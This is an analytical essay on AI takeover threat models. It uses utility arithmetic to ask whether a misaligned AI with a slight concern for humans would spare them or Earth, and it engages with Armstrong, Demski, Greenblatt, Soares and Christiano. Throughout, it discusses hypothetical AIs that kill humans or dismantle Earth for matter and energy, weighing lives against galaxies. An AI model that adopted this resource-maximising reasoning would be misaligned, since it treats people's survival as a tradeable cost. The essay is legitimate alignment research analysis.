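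The substitution works because, wherever the string lies above the curve, an agent with a linear alternative can do at least as well at one end of that straight stretch, where the string meets the curve. *Portfolio selection with exogenous and endogenous transaction costs* (2025) applies the same construction to an investor with S-shaped utility, which steepens before it levels off. It replaces the lower part of the curve with a straight tangent line and keeps the upper part. The curve for the habitat with a shell is also S-shaped. Its tangent from zero touches the curve at about 15 units, and multiplying the slope of that line by A gives 3.96, the value at which the habitat loses everything.

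The string should cover only the amounts the agent has available. For the agent with 5 units, every available amount is worth 0 to the habitat, so the string lies flat. *Relative growth rate optimization under behavioral criterion* uses a "local" envelope for a related reason, because the best choice in its problem depends on only part of the utility function.

Comparing whole packages also gives a guarantee that holds for any shape. If S units would fully satisfy a bounded want and the agent has that many, it could gain A − B·S by giving them all to that want. Whatever it chooses must be at least as good by its own standards, so the want reaches at least a fraction 1 − B·S/A of its ceiling. With A = 100, S = 10 and B = 1, that is 90 per cent, whether the curve is smooth, kinked or has a threshold. If B is 10 or more, the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing.

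### Armstrong's robot

In all these cases the competing term is linear. A thought experiment in Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) shows how much depends on that. ("Goodharting" means pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers.) A robot is on a row of three squares, and each turn it moves one square or stays where it is. One possible reward gives 1 point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for every turn on the right square. The robot thinks the left reward is 50.1 per cent likely to be the correct one and the right reward 49.9 per cent, and it has no way of finding out.

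The agent's best policy is to go left and stay there, even though a turn on the left is worth only 0.002 more in expectation than a turn on the right (0.501 versus 0.499). The two rewards are mutually exclusive, so the agent has to choose between them each turn, and both are linear, so the left is always worth slightly more no matter how many turns the agent has already spent there.

Armstrong argues that this is less unreasonable than it looks. A person might care only about the right reward and not yet know which of the two the robot will find more likely. She would rather have a robot that picks a side and stays there than one that walks back and forth, because every crossing wastes a turn on the centre square. A robot that never paused would waste half its turns there.

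Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, explains in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* why a weight of 49.9 per cent doesn't bring 49.9 per cent of the turns. A weight sets the ratio at which an agent trades one goal against another, but it doesn't directly determine how the agent divides resources. An AI that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples has no reason to turn half the universe into each. It might look for an object that serves as both. If such an object took much more material than a plain staple or paperclip, the AI would do better to make only one of the two.

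Armstrong's post has a version of this with a better result. He adds a square that pays 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one. A turn there has an expected reward of 0.60, more than the 0.501 on the left, so the robot stays on this compromise square. One unit of resource then serves both terms, which the standard objective rules out by requiring x + y = R.

In another version, Armstrong keeps the original three squares but gives both rewards diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there earns a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, the reward falls very slowly, to 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. He also has the robot discount the future slightly, which is equivalent to a small chance that the run ends after each turn. Without discounting, there is no best policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely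 many turns on one side before spending infinitely many on the other. With both changes, the robot returns to each square infinitely often, as long as neither of the two probabilities is zero.

The robot moves back and forth because both rewards fall towards zero with use. Each turn it spends on the left makes the next one there less valuable, while the value of a turn on the right stays the same. Eventually the right square is worth the walk, and later the left one is again. Armstrong thinks this explains why single-minded optimisation seems frightening, because people's own values also have diminishing returns. For them, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be no substitute for one with both.

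A robot that would visit the right square infinitely often can still take a very long time to get there. If the left reward has a probability of 99 per cent, a turn on the right is worth at most 0.01. A turn on the left is worth more than that until log n + 1 reaches 99, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. If the run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each turn, it lasts a thousand turns on average, and the robot will almost certainly never visit the right square. Mildly diminishing returns on both sides protect a goal with a fair-sized weight, but they do little in practice for one with a very small weight.

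Armstrong's argument doesn't cover the case of one linear reward and one diminishing reward, which gives a different result again. Suppose the left reward diminishes by his formula, the right one stays linear, and p is the probability of the left reward. The next turn on the left is worth p/(ln n + 1), and a turn on the right is always worth 1 − p. Ignoring the discount and the turn lost in crossing, the robot leaves the left square when ln n + 1 reaches p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that happens after e⁸, or about 3,000, turns. It never goes back, because the right square's reward doesn't fall as the robot collects it. If p is below one half, the robot never visits the left square.

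This is the standard objective with turns as the resource, and x* is 3,000 turns. The robot spends either a fixed number of turns on the diminishing reward or none, even if the run never ends. So anyone who cites Armstrong's robot to show that an AI will keep returning to some modest concern for humans must also assume that the AI's other goals have diminishing returns.

The discussion under Demski's essay also covered how steeply a goal's value falls when it loses resources. Demski had suggested that a goal may need a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration, since an optimiser might otherwise sacrifice it completely for the others. Armstrong replied that this is right only for a goal roughly linear in resources. He argued that if losing some key ingredient would cause steep losses, a smaller weight can limit them. The table supports him, since the square root term always keeps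 some resources because it is steep near zero. Demski accepted that the analysis needs further assumptions but was reluctant to make them about resources. His caution seems sensible, because it is hard to observe how steep a goal is near zero in an agent that has never been there.

The robot's situation is also artificial because the robot can't learn which reward is correct, as Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, pointed out in a comment. If it could gather evidence, committing early to the more likely reward would almost always be worse. Armstrong agreed.

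### Not knowing how fast returns diminish

A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* observed that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong guess brings back a milder form of the original problem. The commenter also suspected that if an analyst averaged over the candidate curves, weighting each by its probability, the curves whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average.

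They do, and the table's numbers show how badly. Suppose the exponential and the square root are equally likely. The expected marginal value is then

5·e^(−x/10) + 25/√x

which falls to B = 1 at 625 units. The exponential alone would have taken 23. Long before 625 units the exponential has stopped contributing, and the square root draws in all the rest. Even if the square root has a probability of only one quarter, the term still gets 156 units. And if one candidate is linear, the average never levels off completely, so a want that is very probably satiable can behave as if it weren't.

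Armstrong's answer was to renormalise the candidate curves so that the slow ones don't dominate. One way to do this is to rescale each curve so that it runs from 0 to 1 over the agent's whole budget. With a million units to divide, √x becomes √x/1,000, the exponential barely changes, and the concave term's share falls from 625 units to 16. Those 16 units bring the term to 80 per cent of its full-budget value if the exponential is the true curve, but to only 0.4 per cent if the square root is.

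Armstrong concedes in the post that every standard method of renormalising introduces distortions, though he calls them small. This method makes the weights depend on the budget. With 100 units to divide instead of a million, √x becomes √x/10, and the term gets 23 units instead of 16. The agent with the larger budget therefore gives the term less, although its wants and its uncertainty about them are the same.

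## Setting the weights: a fixed exchange rate or a share of the total

A rich woman says she cares slightly about her town's library. She may mean that keeping it open is worth 40 coins to her, or that she would give up as much as a thousandth of her fortune for it. If she owns 40,000 coins, both amounts are 40 coins. If she owns 40 million, the first is still 40 coins, but the second is 40,000.

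Much of the argument over whether a slightly caring AI would spare humans comes from this ambiguity. Nobody can tell the two meanings apart by watching an agent whose wealth never changes, but they lead to very different predictions for an AI that starts with a data centre and ends up with a galaxy.

### The same want with two kinds of weight

With fixed weights, x* doesn't depend on R. With a relative weight it does, because the linear term counts only a share of the total:

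U = A·v(x) + b·(y/R)

The rule for dividing a budget still holds with b/R in place of B, so the agent stops giving to the concave term where

A·v′(x*) = b/R

For the exponential curve, v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), this gives

x* = k·ln(A·R/(b·k))

This holds if R is greater than bk/A. At or below that total, the concave term gets nothing.

Let A = 0.01, b = 1 and k = 10, so bk/A is 1,000. The table compares this agent with one that has the same concave term and a fixed B of 0.0001, which matches the relative weight at R = 10,000.

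| Total R | Relative weight: units to the concave term | Share of its ceiling | Fixed weight: units to the concave term | Share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 23 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 90% | 23 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 99.9% | 23 | 90% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 138 | 99.9999% | 23 | 90% |

With the relative weight, an agent allocates nothing to the concave term when it is poor and nearly enough to satiate that term when it is rich. Each thousandfold increase in R adds 69 units to the allocation.

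The argument from the size of the Solar System therefore works for relative weights, although it fails for fixed ones. If S units would fully satisfy a bounded want, the agent satisfies it to at least 1 − B·S/A of its ceiling. With B = b/R, this bound becomes 1 − b·S/(A·R), which approaches 1 as the total R grows, for any A above zero. Even with A at a billionth, b = 1 and S = 10, a total of a trillion units guarantees at least 99 per cent of the ceiling.

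Here the ratio A/b is the largest share of the total that the agent would give up to satisfy the concave term completely, because giving up a share s lowers the linear term by b·s. In the example that limit is 1 per cent, but the agent gives up only 0.23 per cent at R = 10,000 and 0.007 per cent at R = 1,000,000, because a small amount of resources nearly satisfies the concave term. Similarly, an agent willing to give up a billionth of its resources for something may give up far less.

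### A share of what?

If R in the relative formula is what the agent currently holds, an agent that gives everything to the linear term scores b whether it holds ten units or ten trillion, so it has almost no reason to acquire more. The AI that people worry about takes everything it can reach. For a relative weight to describe that AI, R has to be the total within its reach, including what it hasn't taken yet.

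Bostrom's product of two goals gives a similar result without this difficulty. If U = y·(1 + γ·v(x)), the agent always gains from a larger y, and satisfying the concave term is worth a fixed fraction of y. With γ = 0.01, k = 10 and R = 1,000,000, the concave term gets about 69 units, as in the table.

The agent may also have to decide before it knows how large R is. Suppose the agent in the table thinks totals of 1,000 and 1,000,000 are equally likely. A unit is worth 0.001 in the linear term if the total is 1,000 and 0.000001 if it is 1,000,000. The average is about 0.0005, nearly all of it from the smaller total. If the agent must decide now, it gives the concave term about 7 units. If it can wait until it learns the total, it gives none when the total is 1,000 and 69 when it is 1,000,000. With fixed weights, it wouldn't matter when the agent learned the total, as long as it was sure of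 having x* units.

### Always spending the same share

Some agents spend the same fraction of their resources on something however rich they become, like a household that always gives a tenth of its income to its church. Neither kind of weight makes an agent treat a satiable want this way, because the want's share eventually shrinks as the total grows.

Constant shares come from a sum of two logarithms:

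U = a·ln(x) + (1 − a)·ln(y)

The marginal values are a/x and (1 − a)/y. Setting them equal, with y = R − x, gives x = a·R. The household with a = 0.1 gives 10 coins out of 100 and 100,000 out of a million. Economists call these Cobb–Douglas preferences. They are the only case here in which a weight of 1 per cent leads to spending 1 per cent of the total.

This objective has no linear term. The household's gifts keep pace with its income because each additional coin it keeps is also worth less to it. If its income is ten thousand times larger, the last coin it keeps is worth a ten-thousandth as much to it. An AI with this type of objective would always leave something for humans, but it would have to value its billionth galaxy a billionth as much as its first.

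(A relative weight can also produce a constant share if the concave term is itself a logarithm, because A/x = b/R gives x = (A/b)·R. But a logarithm has no ceiling, so that want can't be satisfied at all.)

### Peaches and apples

In 2025, the two readings of "slight caring" came into conflict in the comments on Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, had argued that an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive could be enough to stop an AI's industrial expansion from killing most of them, since sparing them would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A commenter replied that it is a fallacy to infer a slight percentage of resources from slight caring. If the commenter values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and doesn't care about variety, the commenter will stock no apples, rather than giving them 1 per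 cent of the pantry. Even someone with a modest taste for variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, and so no apples if apples ranked tenth.

In the standard objective, this is the case where both terms are straight lines. It assumes that the two fruits cost the same. (If a peach cost 200 times as much as an apple, the same shopper would buy only apples.)

The commenter then supposed that preserving Earth means the AI loses one galaxy that it could have colonised later. That galaxy may be only a billionth of those within reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars. The commenter concluded that a small motivation isn't enough by itself, and that Greenblatt must be assuming either that the AI's other wants have steeply diminishing returns or that it has a drive for variety.

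Greenblatt denied assuming either. He said that an extremely small motivation meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and that he would call what the commenter described "slight preferences". He accepted that an AI might prefer to preserve Earth and still sacrifice it for a galaxy, but said that such an AI wouldn't care in the way he was predicting. An agent that did would still allocate a billionth of its resources to what it cared about, "even if you learn that you are extremely rich".

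The most natural way to set the weights is relative to the total the AI can reach. Suppose that total is a billion galaxies, together worth b to the linear term, and that saving Earth is worth A. Each galaxy is then worth b/10⁹, so the AI gives up a galaxy to save Earth if A/b is more than a billionth. With fixed weights, a galaxy is worth the same however many others there are, so A would have to exceed the value of a galaxy's hundred billion stars for the AI to make the same trade.

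This also clears up the disagreement about diminishing returns. Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on them within a given total, since under a relative weight the AI values its billionth galaxy as much as its first. But it does assume that a galaxy is worth less to an AI that can reach more of them. That is a substantial assumption about the AI's preferences, and the commenter was right to ask for a reason to expect it.

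A fixed exchange rate can still be generous. A reader of the same notes on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star that humans use. The reader thought it very unlikely that training would produce such an AI. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars. It would therefore slow its expansion to spare them, though it wouldn't give them a star of their own. But it would kill them if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which would be worth 12,500 times as much to it as all those people.

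### Which reading is more natural

Greenblatt's main evidence is human behaviour. An AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour humans just because they already use some of it, but many human motives aren't like that. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone took so few. He considers a similar kindness in AIs natural, though not guaranteed, and doesn't expect it to depend on "exactly how big is the cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources in space that an AI could ever reach.

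The galaxy example shows that many people would refuse one particular trade, but not why. Somebody might refuse because human lives have an enormous fixed value, because she would give up a certain fraction of whatever she owned for them, or because she won't kill for any gain. The last reason isn't a weight in a sum. To tell a fixed rate from a relative one, we would have to ask her again with a different number of galaxies on offer, and with a different number that she already owns.

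The commenter agreed that relative caring makes sense of some human behaviour, and of "parliaments of subagents", minds whose parts each have some say. But it seemed a bad fit for generic agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does. In the commenter's toy model, an AI decides what to do with galaxies partly at random, with a higher probability of choosing what it values more. One option is to preserve Earth. If the AI can do this in one step, it will sometimes choose to, so a slight preference gets a slight share. But if preserving Earth takes a long plan, the AI has many chances to switch to another option. If the probability of choosing Earth is one in a hundred at each step, the probability of completing a three-step plan is one in a million. An AI's quick answer about what it would choose may therefore tell us little about what it does over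 a long project.

Another commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share human scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a huge quantity hardly more than about a modest one. The commenter argued that the trait, in its general form, would badly damage many of the AI's abilities. That claim seems too strong for a relative weight. At any given total, an AI with a relative weight makes the same choices as one with a fixed weight of B = b/R, so it is just as good at engineering or planning. The two differ only when the total changes or when they don't know it. The objection is stronger if R means current holdings, because the AI would then lack a reason to increase them.

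Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence might well have preferences that aren't entirely linear, or that concern more than the final arrangement of matter, perhaps in very inhuman ways. He later estimated about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

### Shares have to add up

A later commenter on Redwood Research's notes described two ways an AI could care about humans and still not spare them. As in the peaches case, it might choose the best use for each block of resources separately, and helping humans might always be a use it values but never the one it values most. Or it might try to give humans a small fraction of its wealth, but want to do the same for a practically endless number of other things.

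In a sum of logarithms, each want's share of the total is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so a trillion equally strong wants get a trillionth each. That is too little to spare humans if doing so takes a billionth. In the standard objective, by contrast, adding another small want doesn't reduce what the other small wants get, as long as the linear term still gets something.

The arithmetic also limits what one can learn from Yudkowsky's example of Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77.18, about half a billionth of his wealth. Giving the same amount to each of 8 billion people would take about $617 billion, which is more than he has. He may well spend a constant share of his fortune on each of several things, but he can't give half a billionth of it to every stranger. An AI that spared humanity would face one such request instead of 8 billion, unless it cared about many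 other things to the same degree.

### What $100 a year can show

Two years earlier, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued from human spending in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). Soares maintains that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them for their energy and matter, or to prevent them from building a rival. Christiano asked for numbers, and guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most people and most societies, he wrote, would spend far more than a trillionth of what they have on many minor goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. For all of humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year. Because the AI would gain so little by killing humans, he argued, even a tiny preference for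 or against their survival would matter more than the extra resources.

The spending is good evidence that minds can have many small concerns, and that some of them are strong enough to act on. It is much weaker evidence that the spending would grow as fast as wealth, because a fixed weight, a relative weight and a sum of logarithms can all produce $100 a year at today's level of wealth.

Human wealth has never come near the level at issue. Yudkowsky puts the sunlight that reaches Earth at less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. If there are a billion reachable galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of the total is 100 million stars. If those stars are like the Sun, they emit about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as much light as Earth receives. Someone who spends a few dollars on a god she doesn't believe in therefore hasn't shown that she would spend 100 million stars on it.

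A trillionth is also too small an amount to be a meaningful test for a single person. A trillionth of a year is about 30 microseconds, so anyone who thinks about a goal for one second in a year has given it some 30,000 times that amount. Almost any concern that shows up in someone's behaviour therefore passes the test. People can't act on a goal in amounts that small, but an AI dividing up galaxies could deliberately spend a trillionth of them, or much less, on a goal.

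Another difficulty with humanity as a whole is that its money belongs to many people. Suppose one shopper in a hundred likes only apples and the others like only peaches. Apples then get 1 per cent of the town's spending, and still do when everybody is a thousand times richer, although no shopper divides her money between the two. Humanity spends more than $100 a year on a great many goals because somebody cares a lot about each of them. We can learn little from this about an AI with one set of preferences and one budget, but rather more about a world of many AIs with different preferences, or about one AI whose parts each control some of its resources.

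A small concern may come to nothing even if it is sincere. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at fulfilling tiny priorities that need few resources and are unlike anything else they are doing, partly because of transaction costs. Noticing the goal, making a plan and carrying it out takes some minimum effort, whatever the goal is worth. In the standard objective, this effort is a fixed set-up cost, like the shell of the habitat. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might handle such priorities better. The set-up cost does become negligible as the total grows if the weight is relative, but if the weight is fixed, more wealth doesn't help, and the concern has to be worth the set-up cost from the start.

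Soares replied that he too thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubted that actual humans would benefit. His essay says that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, once it is fully capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. This dispute is about where an AI's weights would come from, so evidence from human spending doesn't settle it either.

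### When technology improves

Technology changes how much each term gets out of a unit of resource. Let g be the factor by which it improves the linear use and h the factor by which it improves the concave use. With fixed weights the objective becomes

U = A·v(h·x) + B·g·y

Write z for h·x, the amount the concave term effectively receives. One more unit of resource adds A·h·v′(z) in the concave use and B·g in the linear use, so the agent stops where

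A·v′(z*) = B·g/h

The concave term's final level of satisfaction therefore depends only on the ratio g/h, which is why doubling productivity in both uses left it unchanged in the earlier example.

With a relative weight, the linear term instead counts its output as a share of the most the agent could produce with all its resources. That maximum is g·R, so the linear term is b·(g·y)/(g·R), and g cancels. The table shows both versions for the exponential curve with A = 100, k = 10 and R = 100. The fixed weight is B = 1 and the relative weight is b = 100, so the two versions agree before any improvement.

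| Improvement | Fixed weight: units to the concave term | Share of its ceiling | Relative weight: units to the concave term | Share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 90% | 23 | 90% |
| Linear use tenfold | 0 | 0% | 23 | 90% |
| Both uses tenfold | 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 | 99% |
| Concave use tenfold | 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 | 99% |

If only the linear use improves tenfold, fixed weights shift resources to it from the concave use, but the division stays the same with a relative weight or a sum of logarithms.

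Soares's essay gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. People had kept most of them for work, and when that work no longer paid for their upkeep, the horses that remained were the ones people enjoyed having around. Cows still produce something that people can't make better from the same ingredients, but if lab-grown meat succeeds, he expects their numbers might collapse too. In both cases, the animals that remain are those that somebody wants for their own sake, and even they must be worth their upkeep.

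A commenter on Redwood Research's notes made a calculation of this kind for humans. The commenter's plausible lower bound was that a kilogram of matter arranged as a computer could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that weight in supporting matter, the matter used to keep them alive for one second could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations. The commenter put this at roughly 3 billion years of work for all the computers that now exist, and concluded that humans would not survive in their bodies after a misaligned AI took over.

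Better computers give an AI more reason not to spare humans only if the exchange rate is fixed. They let the 8,000 kilograms per person perform more operations, but they do the same for every other kilogram. The matter for 8 billion people comes to 64 trillion kilograms, which is about a hundred-billionth of the mass of Earth whether a kilogram performs ten operations a second or 10³⁵. An AI willing to give up a certain fraction of its resources therefore has no more reason to refuse after the improvement than before, while an AI that assigns each operation a fixed value may no longer spare humans.

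An AI could also make the concave use more efficient. By Greenblatt's estimate, keeping people alive only as software might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with under a billionth for preserving Earth. If software people satisfy the AI's concern, this saving could offset as much as a thousandfold gain in the linear use. A concern for people in their bodies leaves much less room for improvement, because a body needs roughly the same food, air and warmth whatever the AI invents. Under fixed weights, that kind of concern is the most likely to lose out as the AI's other technology advances.

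## When both terms want the same object: Earth's matter

So far, one unit of the resource has been as good as another. The woman with 100 coins doesn't care which coins she spends on meals, but she won't accept another table in place of her grandfather's. The dealer offers her 30 coins for the table's wood, and she also has a stack of old planks in the shed.

If the dealer needs wood for a single job, she can sell him the planks for the same 30 coins and keep the table at no cost. If he buys all the wood he can get, the spare planks don't protect the table, because she will sell them whether or not she keeps it, and keeping it costs her 30 coins.

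### Four combinations

We can treat Earth like the table by splitting the total R into two parts. Let E be the number of ordinary units the linear term could get from Earth, after subtracting the units used to take it apart. The other R − E units lie elsewhere. What the agent does with Earth depends on whether other matter could replace it for each term.

Suppose other matter can replace Earth's for both terms. Earth is then E units in a common pool, and by the rule for a shared budget, the concave term gets something if A·v′(0) > B. If people need a minimum amount of matter to live on, say h units including those used to move them, the agent provides it if A > B·h. It has no reason to provide it on Earth unless Earth would yield fewer than h units.

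Now suppose the concave term insists on Earth, while the linear term only wants matter. If Earth's survival is worth A to the concave term and nothing else will do, the agent keeps Earth if

A > B·E

This is the woman's choice when the dealer buys everything, with B·E in place of the 30 coins.

The linear term might instead depend on Earth itself, while the people covered by the concave term could live anywhere. Let L be Earth's value under the linear term. The agent gives up L if it leaves people where they are and B·h if it moves them. It chooses the smaller loss, and it looks after them at all only if A exceeds that loss.

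If neither side accepts a substitute, the agent keeps Earth for the concave term if

A > L

The table applies all four conditions to one set of numbers: A = 100, B = 1, E = 300, h = 5 and L = 500.

| Substitutes will do for | The concave term gets what it wants if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | A·v′(0) > B, or A > B·h if people need a minimum amount | People live elsewhere, and the linear term gets Earth |
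| The linear term only | A > B·E | 100 is less than 300, so the concave term gets nothing |
| The concave term only | A is greater than the smaller of L and B·h | People live elsewhere, and the linear side gets Earth |
| Neither term | A > L | 100 is less than 500, so the concave term gets nothing |

Earth doesn't survive in any row, but people do in two of them. If R becomes a hundred times larger and the weights are fixed, every row stays the same. With a relative weight, B falls from 1 to 0.01, and keeping Earth reduces the linear term by 3 instead of 300. An agent that accepts substitutes for Earth in its linear term now keeps Earth, but one that wants Earth itself still doesn't, because L is the value of one planet, not of a share of the total.

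### "It could use asteroids instead"

*But why would the AI kill us?* addresses the objection that an AI might leave people alone and mine asteroids, since Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. Soares replies that an indifferent AI can harvest both. He argues that it would have reason to harvest the biosphere if the biosphere contains more energy than the AI would use to extract it, even though the Sun supplies far more.

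The standard objective gives the same answer. An agent that puts everything into the linear term gets B·R, and one that leaves Earth out gets B·(R − E). The difference is B·E. The asteroids are in both totals, so they cancel no matter how many there are.

The objection that the AI could use asteroids instead of Earth holds only if the AI needs a fixed amount of matter. If it needed 200 units and could find them elsewhere, it would lose nothing by leaving Earth alone. But an unlimited linear term increases with every added unit of matter, so maximizing it means taking the asteroids and then Earth as well.

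One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that burning the biosphere would provide energy only briefly. Another replied that an AI could burn it first and then put solar panels on the same land.

Some uses of matter have a limit, even for an AI that wants unlimited energy. Another commenter doubted that the Solar System has enough material to enclose the Sun. But Mercury, Venus and Mars could supply a shell one metre thick with about 190 times the Sun's surface area, based on their masses and densities in a University of Rochester table. A reply to the commenter had estimated only about ten times. The same material would make a shell about 4 millimetres thick at Earth's distance from the Sun. An AI that wanted matter only for such a shell might not need Earth's, though it might still want the sunlight that falls on Earth. But if it also had an unlimited use for computers, it could use whatever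 matter remained.

Asteroids also contain far too little matter to replace Earth. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, estimated each belt's mass from its gravitational pull on the planets, using more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft. The main asteroid belt has about 0.0004 of Earth's mass, and the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune, has about 0.02. An AI that wanted one Earth's worth of matter couldn't get it from the two belts combined.

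Even if the AI cared about no one, it might leave Earth alone if taking it apart used at least as many resources as it yielded, since E would then be zero or less. Matter is harder to get into space from Earth than from smaller bodies. Earth's escape speed is 11.2 kilometres a second, compared with 4.3 on Mercury, so each kilogram takes about seven times as much energy to lift. Dismantling the whole planet would take roughly 40 million joules per kilogram, which adds up to about a week of the Sun's output. For an AI that can collect a large part of that output, E is therefore probably well above zero.

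How hard matter is to extract does affect the order in which the AI uses it. An AI that is short of machines has to choose where to dig first, and it loses little or nothing by leaving Earth for later while it still has easier matter to work through. An observer who sees the AI mining asteroids but not Earth therefore can't tell whether it has spared Earth or just hasn't got to it yet.

### Earth's price in matter

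The share of available matter that the AI gives up by keeping Earth depends on what it can build with. Jessica Taylor's *on eating the sun* (2025) starts from a result by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the limits of an ideal one-kilogram computer. The maximum number of calculations per second is proportional to the computer's energy, nearly all of which is contained in its mass. At that limit, a kilogram of hydrogen is as useful for computing as a kilogram of iron, so the Sun contains most of the useful matter nearby. An AI with less advanced technology might need solid material, which would limit it to rock and metal.

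| What the linear use can be made from | Amount in the Solar System, in Earth masses | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Any matter, including the Sun's | about 333,000 | 3 millionths |
| The eight planets | about 447 | 0.22% |
| The four rocky planets | 1.98 | 50.5% |

The masses in the University of Central Florida's *Appendix F* also make Earth half of the rocky planets' total. Venus has 0.815 of Earth's mass, Mars 0.11 and Mercury 0.055. Including the asteroid belt makes no visible difference to Earth's share, but being able to mine the Sun would, because the Sun contains several thousand Earth masses of elements heavier than helium. The figure of one half therefore applies to an AI that can take planets apart but can't reach the Sun's interior.

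These shares matter if the weight is relative. Replacing B with b/R changes the condition for keeping Earth to A/b > E/R, which means that the largest share of the total the agent would give up for Earth must exceed Earth's own share. If an AI confined to the Solar System can use any matter, it would need to be willing to give up just over 3 millionths of the total, and a slight concern for Earth could be enough. If it can use only rock, it would need to be willing to give up more than half, which takes more than a slight concern.

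If the AI can reach other stars, the choice of material matters much less. Assuming for simplicity that every star has planets like the Sun's, Earth holds about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of the rock in a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ of all the matter. Both shares are far below one billionth, Redwood Research's upper estimate of what the AI would lose by preserving Earth. Greenblatt's estimate is much higher because he expects most of the loss to come from slowing the AI's expansion, rather than from the matter it gives up.

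With fixed weights, the decision depends on the absolute amount of matter rather than its share of the total. Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms for each of 8 billion people. At Earth's average density, that is a cube about 5 kilometres on a side. The AI would have to value each person more than a computer made from that cube to keep the planet for their sake. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes allowed 8,000 kilograms per person for a body and its supporting matter, which is about one 90-billionth of the mass of the cube. A planet is a very wasteful way to keep people alive, because nearly all of its mass lies far below anything they use.

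### An AI that wants Earth in particular

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, in which case neither side would accept a substitute. He lists this with other preferences that go beyond maximising resources, such as impatience to colonise space or dislike of humans. He thinks such preferences are more likely to cause humanity's death than a wholly indifferent AI killing people incidentally for their resources.

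A linear term alone can't produce a want like this, because B·y counts every unit equally. The objective needs a separate term that adds L if Earth becomes a data centre. Such a want is easy to confuse with the practical advantages of building on Earth, where power stations, factories and cables already exist. Those advantages raise E, the yield in ordinary units, and they shrink as the AI builds the same things elsewhere. To tell the two apart, an analyst can ask whether the AI would still want Earth if it had equally good facilities on Mars.

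The difference affects Christiano's argument that an AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference for their survival would outweigh the gain. A tiny preference for using Earth would also outweigh that gain. If the AI would give up a billionth of everything it can reach to keep humans on Earth, but two billionths to have its data centre there, it would build the data centre. Christiano accepts in general terms that tiny preferences could decide the matter "one way or the other". Because so few resources are at stake, small preferences are decisive, and the outcome depends on which of them is larger.

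Whether the two uses can share the planet also matters. In the example with A = 100 and L = 500, the data centre wins if it's all or nothing. Now suppose that a data centre on part of Earth's surface is worth the corresponding part of 500, and that people are nearly satisfied with a small area. If z is the fraction of the surface they keep, let

v(z) = 1 − e^(−z/0.01)

The first bit of surface adds to the concave term at a rate of 100/0.01 = 10,000 per whole Earth, far above the data centre's 500. The rule for dividing a budget applies again, with Earth's surface as the budget. Although the two weights are the same ones that led to complete loss, the agent now leaves people a reserve of about 3 per cent of the surface. This gives the concave term 95 of its possible 100 and reduces the data centre's value by 15.

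This division may not be physically possible. Greenblatt mentions that rapid industrial expansion could boil the oceans, and that heat would also reach a reserve covering 3 per cent of the planet.

### Keeping part of Earth

When the agent can keep all of Earth, some of it or none, it has to compare three totals. Let e be the number of units it can take while leaving the chosen part habitable. Leaving out what it gets from elsewhere, which is the same each time, the totals are:

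- the whole of Earth kept: A·v(whole)
- a habitable part kept: A·v(part) + B·e
- nothing kept: B·E

Preserving only part of Earth may add nothing to the concave term. If the term reflects concern for people who need a stable climate, preserving one continent under a ruined atmosphere doesn't satisfy it. The term then has a threshold, and the agent must again choose between preserving all of Earth and none of it.

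Even when the part is worth a lot, the compromise may save the agent very little. Suppose the AI leaves people half of Earth's surface and mines the other half to a depth of 10 kilometres. It gets only about a thousandth of Earth's matter. The rest has to stay, because it supports the ground people stand on and its gravity holds their air. If Earth would yield 1,000 units and B = 1, mining half the surface yields about 1 unit and leaves 999 unused.

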